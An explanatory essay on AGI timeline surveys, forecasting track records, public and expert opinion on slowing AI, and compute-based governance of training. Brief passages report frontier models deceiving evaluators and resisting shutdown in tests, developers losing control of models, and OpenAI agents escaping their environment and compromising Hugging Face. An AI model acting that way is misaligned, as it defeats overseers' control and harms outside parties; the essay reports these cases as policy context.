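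In a third question, the team asked researchers how far their own area had come toward human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the typical area would reach it in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. For HLMI, the first group's combined answers reached a 50% chance at 17 years, and the second group's at 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

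### How thousands of answers become one year

Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. To get a single date, Grace and colleagues took three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points.
2. For every future year, average the probabilities on all the curves.
3. Find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years directly would not have worked because a few people typed enormous numbers, which raised the average answer for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years.

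A few high forecasts can pull the mean probability far above the median, the middle answer. If three people give a milestone a 5%, 5% and 80% chance of happening by 2060, the mean is 30% but the median is 5%. The real answers on full automation were much like this. Most respondents gave it a very low probability by 2060 and a minority gave it a high one, so the mean was far above the median.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data. He combined the answers about tasks and occupations, used curves that passed exactly through each person's points, and took the median instead of the mean, though he had very little confidence that the median was better. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. So 2047, 2073 and 2116 are all defensible summaries of one survey, although he found that people quote 2047 far more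 often than 2116.

He was much more confident that summaries should show how far the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation of tasks or jobs by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%, so no single year can represent both groups.

### The survey from December 2024

Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but the change in expectations behind "sooner than we thought" was already 21 months old when the results came out. The researchers answered before DeepSeek released R1 and eight months before the release of GPT-5.

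The researchers seem to have been especially far off about when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected AI to need 27 years, or until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. By December 2024 the median forecast had moved later, to about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, the month the December 2024 survey came out.

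In the FAQ, Grace advises readers to treat the survey's forecasts as "rough estimates" and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Knowing how AI works doesn't make researchers good at forecasting it. Grace defends the forecasts by arguing that policymakers have to act on some view of the future anyway, and that many informed guesses are often better than one unstated guess.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

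The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel its own AGI question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. To count as AGI, a system must do non-physical work better than most professionals did in 2025, within a cost limit. It must also be commercially available, so a model that a company keeps to itself doesn't count.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

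The institute's own heading speaks of "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to read as a 50% chance by 2050. But the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
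| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches

0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%

This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057 or 2058. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers and because the probability may not rise evenly between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters' date would move later by a similar amount if their answers were equally spread out.

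HLMI is a stricter standard than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical work, covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Anyone with consistent views should therefore expect LEAP's AGI first, allowing for the time needed for a commercial release and for the panel to agree. Yet LEAP's experts gave the late 2050s, later than the 2047 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, even though LEAP's experts had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The definitions can't explain that difference, so it must come from the people surveyed, the wording or the way the answers were combined.

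An earlier LEAP question drew public criticism. In the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the institute's summary that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but a predicted share of the panel is different from a probability that the scenario will happen. Someone who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but thinks a quarter of the panel will disagree, should answer 25%, even though their own probability of rapid progress is zero.

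A writer known as titotal published a detailed account of the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its announcement, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot, such as household robots that can make coffee. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, although one of the report's authors replied that "slow" would still be their best match. The AGI question avoids the first problem because panelists give a probability directly, but the answer still depends on when other panelists will be convinced.

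### What company leaders and other close observers expect

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. Hassabis said in autumn 2026 that he expected AGI within three years, and his standard for AGI includes every human cognitive ability. Legg has put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

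In November 2026, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led several outside observers to bring their forecasts forward. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. The AI Futures Project moved its date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. These forecasters were all responding to the same assessment, so their forecasts are not independent support for one another. Mowshowitz also discusses the many people the assessment didn't persuade.

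Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, covered the new mood under the headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" describes the early end of a forecast rather than the middle. The forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a journalist could have written nearly the same headline about that survey.

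### Why the dates differ by decades

| Forecast | Made in | What has to exist | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Legg | | Minimal AGI | None stated | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | Autumn 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | None stated | Within three years |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | October 2023 | HLMI | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |
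| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | It arrives before 2100 | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | It arrives before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
| LEAP experts, overall | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | None | 50% by about 2057 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | None stated | 50% by 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive years before HLMI, which must be able to rewire a house. But Hassabis uses one of the most demanding definitions and gives one of the earliest dates, so he must also expect much faster progress than the LEAP experts do.

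The biggest substantive disagreement is probably over whether AI that can do research would quickly produce better AI. If it would, the step from a very good AI programmer to a system that beats every professional might take months. If not, each remaining weakness could take years of separate work. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30 years. The AI Futures Project expects a much faster transition.

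Company leaders' early dates for AGI may reflect a combination of better information, self-interest and prior belief. Leaders see unreleased models and internal measurements, whereas most academics and professional forecasters work from published results that may be months old. Leaders also need investors to believe in their plans, and people who doubted that AGI was near were less likely to start companies to build it.

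Forecasts of distant events are also much less stable than forecasts of near ones. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved by 13 years and the date for full automation by 48, from 2164 to 2116. Little that happened in those months could justify a 48-year change, so respondents probably had no firm way to choose between the two dates.

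### How well forecasters have done

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts include Todd's own, most of which he made as a member of LEAP. The experts' coding forecast in this table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

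| Measure | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Experts: 14% in 2026 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
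| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | Interval included the result | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $225 billion for all frontier companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | Researchers in 2024: about 2054 | 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Apparently in September 2026 |

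Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks just by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they predict will happen in six months takes six to 18 months.

Some forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The LEAP experts surveyed in late 2025 expected the best coding score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. This nearly happened again in the wave that included the AGI question. When that survey opened, the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

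Those experts also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028 and the public by 2037. In October, Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in spring 2027.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts missed. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

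AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Among LEAP's experts, the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress, and Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

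### How much that record is worth

The five misses are all in the same direction, but they aren't independent. FrontierMath, programming scores and task lengths all depend on how fast the best models improve. Someone who underestimated that would get every one wrong, so the five misses may amount to little more than one mistake. A forecaster who underestimated progress over 18 unusually fast months might also still be right over 20 years.

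Benchmarks can exaggerate progress too. The hard set in LiveCodeBench Pro had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that when the survey was running, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 then solved five, which raised the best score from 7% to 33%, but the share of problems that at least one model had solved rose only from 20% to 33%.

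Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. LEAP defines AGI by its ability to do professional jobs, so economic effects matter at least as much as mathematics scores. AI can get much better at tests before companies find it useful across a whole occupation.

In mathematics, however, success on the FrontierMath benchmark was a better guide to original work than Todd had thought. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI crossed it quickly and by October 2026 had solved hundreds of important open problems.

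Forecasters have sometimes expected progress too soon. When Grace and colleagues repeated 18 questions about specific tasks from the 2016 survey, researchers gave later dates for 15 of them. Some company leaders' predictions have also clearly failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five prominent predictions it could settle by September. The failures include Musk's prediction for 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately picks the most prominent claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate the same people's ordinary forecasts are.

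The recent record is a good reason to move the surveys' AGI dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. A forecaster whose predicted date for a coding test was five years too late isn't necessarily five years too late on AGI, which may depend on abilities that no test in the table measures.

### Did the cheap models change any forecast?

No published forecast series shows a change that its authors attributed to the cheap models of January 2025. The big surveys could hardly have detected one, because neither asked the same question before and after those models came out. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, just before R1's release, and LEAP began the following summer with different people and different questions.

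The AI Futures Project explains its revisions. The reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues listed in April 2026 all concern what AI could do, not the cost of training it. In November, Lifland and colleagues again changed their dates because of the speed of progress.

This doesn't prove that cheaper training contributed nothing, because some forecasters, like Amodei, had already accounted for it in their forecasts. Others may have taken R1 as evidence that reasoning models were easy to reproduce and would improve quickly. That would be a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it would be based on how well the method worked rather than on its cost.

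## Read surveys on whether AGI is wanted

If AGI has come closer, that is good news only for people who want it. Surveys rarely ask directly whether people do. They ask whether AI will do good, whether anyone should pursue AGI, how fast development should go or who should own the result. News reports often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, but someone can expect AGI to do good, want it to arrive later and still oppose a ban on research into it.

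Another problem with public polls is that they usually ask about "AI" rather than AGI. A person who says that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of driverless trucks or data centers.

### Will it do good?

Most researchers expect more good than harm, but many of these optimists also see a real chance of disaster. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Grace and colleagues found that 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a chance of at least 5%. That is about a third of everyone who answered:

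0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33

A journalist could truthfully describe these people as optimistic or as worried about extinction.

University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers about AI in general. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% expected more benefits than risks, 33% expected about as much of each and 9% expected more risks. The middle option may explain why 54% is lower than AI Impacts' 68%. If the 33% who chose it had been forced to pick a side and had split evenly, about 70% of respondents would have expected more benefits.

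LEAP put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published these results:

| Expected effect of AI over the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very positive for the United States | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People get better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | | 36.9% |
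| People get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Overall, experts are more hopeful than the public by about 15 percentage points, but the two groups are equally gloomy about relationships. The experts may know more about what AI can do, and they are also more likely to have jobs and savings that depend on it.

The panel also rated how big AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The scale measures only the size of the impact, and a disaster could score as high as a cure for cancer, so the rise doesn't show growing enthusiasm.

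### Should anyone pursue it, and who should own it?

In its 2025 survey, the AAAI asked researchers about AGI itself, which is unusual. 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until its safety was assured.

The two answers are consistent. The 77% chose a priority, and they might welcome an AGI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. The 70% rejected one policy, a halt that could last forever if nobody managed to assure safety. Many of them might accept a shorter pause or a limit on the largest training runs. As with the survey's question about scaling, the percentages probably cover only the respondents who chose to answer questions about AGI.

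82% of respondents thought that AGI developed by a private company should be publicly owned. This is the largest of the three majorities, but also the vaguest result. "Publicly owned" could mean owned by one government or by an international body, and an American who wants the US government to own AGI might hate the idea of China's government owning it. A researcher who would prefer that nobody built AGI could also choose public ownership as the less bad option.

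A survey of national-security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked a better question about whether to go ahead, because it compared the risk people expect with the risk they would accept. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI. By their own estimates, most respondents should have had doubts about that push. The survey closed before several incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models, and the report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure those incidents would have influenced the answers.

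### How fast?

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said AI is moving "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

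Researchers' views are less clear. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found no agreement among researchers on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In November 2026, Sandle reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

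This may not reverse the AAAI result, because "slowing or stopping" adds two answers together. The total is the same whether 50% want to slow down and 5% want to stop or 5% want to slow down and 50% want to stop, but only the second result would contradict the AAAI's 70%. A researcher who wants slower development but no halt belongs to both majorities. The two surveys also asked different people different questions, so the difference between them can't measure how far opinion moved. Anyone relying on the new figure needs to know how many people answered, how the organizers found them and how the answers divided between slowing and stopping.

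The evidence of a change is better for people who work at the leading companies. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In July, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

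The statement is more modest than many descriptions of it. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their argument has three steps:

1. Leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems.
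2. Society may therefore need the option to buy time.
3. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for doing it together don't exist.

The signers' personal comments show that they want different things, so not every signature should be counted as a vote for a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" and wants to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that coordination may be needed, and would like companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government gets involved.

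We also can't infer from a petition what share of employees agree, because nobody counts the people who read it and decided not to sign. It does show that senior people at several competing companies support it. Some of that support may be self-interested, since companies in the lead could gain from an agreement that preserves everyone's current position.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. By September, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

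### How wording and sampling change the answers

The sharpest dispute over wording is about extinction. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to take part after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in the threat, and that this wording promotes the idea.

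AI Impacts replied to several criticisms in its FAQ. It had tried four wordings of the extinction question and got similar answers. It also rejected the claim that only a handful of people had answered, since 97% and 95% of respondents answered the two types of question that mentioned extinction. These replies don't fully answer Dietterich, because four wordings can share the same slant, and people put off by the whole survey aren't counted as having skipped a question.

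Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A writer can therefore find a question to support saying that either "half of AI researchers" or "a minority" hold this view.

The UCL researchers asked, "What worries you most about AI?" and let people answer in their own words, without suggesting any answers. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that the existential threat is not the main worry for most AI researchers.

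That result is consistent with AI Impacts', though the two sound opposed. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Asking for the greatest worry doesn't record the second greatest, while asking about extinction brings up a possibility that the respondent might not have thought of that day. The open question is better for learning what researchers have on their minds, and the probability question for learning how large they think a particular risk is.

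Polls of the public have the same weakness. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results for Quinnipiac, noted that people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm. The poll also found 86% support for independent safety standards. Since that is more than the share concerned about survival, many supporters must have had other reasons.

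In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important goal for the government, and nearly as many said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These ratings give a rough order of priorities, but respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll doesn't show how much innovation they would give up for more control.

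Survey results also depend on which experts are asked. In the UCL survey, 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics' views were closer to the public's. A survey that recruits mainly from companies will therefore make experts look more permissive than one that recruits from universities.

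### The reasons on each side

Much of the disagreement is about what a delay would achieve. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, lists the main arguments. Opponents of early rules say that AI spreads expertise and lets small businesses operate on a scale that once required a large firm, and that premature rules would sacrifice those gains and give ground to China. Supporters answer that frontier models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, that the abilities behind faster drug discovery also make biological weapons easier to build, and that failures that are manageable today would be intolerable in critical infrastructure or defense.

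A small calculation shows why people who agree about the risks can still disagree about waiting. Suppose AGI would bring N years of benefits, and an immediate launch has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that destroys all of them. A delay of d years lowers that chance to 9%. Waiting is better if

0.91 × (N − d) > 0.90 × N

or roughly d < 0.011 × N. For someone who counts only the next 40 years, one percentage point of safety is worth about five months of delay. For someone who counts the next thousand years, it's worth 11 years. The calculation treats every year as equally valuable and ignores the possibility that a less careful rival gets there first.

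That last possibility is the most common objection to slowing down. Axios quoted the US Treasury as replying that "you can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, didn't see why America had to do something just because China was doing it. The signers of the July statement accept that nobody will slow down alone, but they see this as a reason to make a joint slowdown possible. That might still fail, and CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks it could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

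Another objection concerns freedom. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports a November debate in which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The amount of surveillance needed depends largely on how many chips a dangerous training run requires, and that number falls as training gets cheaper.

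### What falling costs change

Cheaper training lets more companies, universities and countries build strong models. Competition among them lowers prices for users and makes it less likely that one company or government will control the technology. People who fear concentrated power more than accidents have good reason to welcome this.

Cheaper training complicates public ownership. If only one developer could afford to build AGI, a government could in principle buy or take over that developer. If ten can afford it a few years later, owning the first gives the public a share of the profits but little control over the other nine.

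The biggest effect is on attempts to restrain development. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines a plan in which governments ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and check each other's compliance. The plan is practical because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, which are hard to hide. Milder policies, such as slowing development or requiring particular safety methods, would need similar monitoring.

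More efficient training undermines this in two ways. Developers could train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows, so governments have to keep lowering the limit. And the model eventually fits on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If each year's methods need 1/r as much compute as the last, the number of GPUs needed for the same run in the same time falls from N₀ to N in

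t = ln(N₀ ÷ N) ÷ ln r

years. Starting from 100,000 GPUs, that gives:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 1,000 GPUs are enough | Time until one GPU is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 10× | 2 years | 5 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

The last column shows the case where Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible. The high rates matter more here than in a forecast of the first AGI, because they measure catch-up. Faster chips would shorten these times further. But some of the largest past efficiency gains appeared mainly in big training runs, so a small hidden cluster might benefit less than the table suggests. Nobody knows whether one GPU could ever be enough to train AGI.

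Governments could try to stop training costs from falling by restricting research into better methods. Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would be necessary to hold back progress for more than a few months. They might involve tracking leading researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which is feasible while there are fairly few of them. If AI systems learn to do the research, limits on human researchers will achieve much less. A published method that made training ten times cheaper would be a serious setback for such a policy, though people trying to widen access would welcome it.

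A joint pause also gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who both stop. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement. After two years of full compliance, it would need only about six, so the leader would have less time to detect cheating and respond. In the baseline case, the two sides would need to review the agreement by around month 19, or month 25 if both do matching safety research in the meantime.

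The same model gives an 80% chance of global catastrophe if the two race, 29% if the leader pauses alone at the best moment and works on safety, and 6.7% if both pause for two years. These figures depend on levels of danger that the modelers chose in advance and on how long AI would take to improve itself at full speed. When the modelers lengthened that period from 18 to 36 months, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause rose to 26.1%. The order of the three options, which is more informative than any of the percentages, stayed the same.

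Timing matters because governments could permanently lose some of their options for restraining AI. A model that took 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few, and its files would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so no government could convince another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. He recommends acting early to preserve the option of restraint, because governments may not notice when they lose it.

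Someone who doubts that AGI is dangerous can reasonably object to maintaining that option, since the monitoring has drawbacks even if governments never use the option. But the drawbacks of waiting to decide grow as training gets cheaper. Today, inspectors would mostly have to watch large data centers. If the same training run could be done on a thousand chips, they would have to look inside ordinary businesses and universities, and Hodak's warning about surveillance would be much harder to dismiss.
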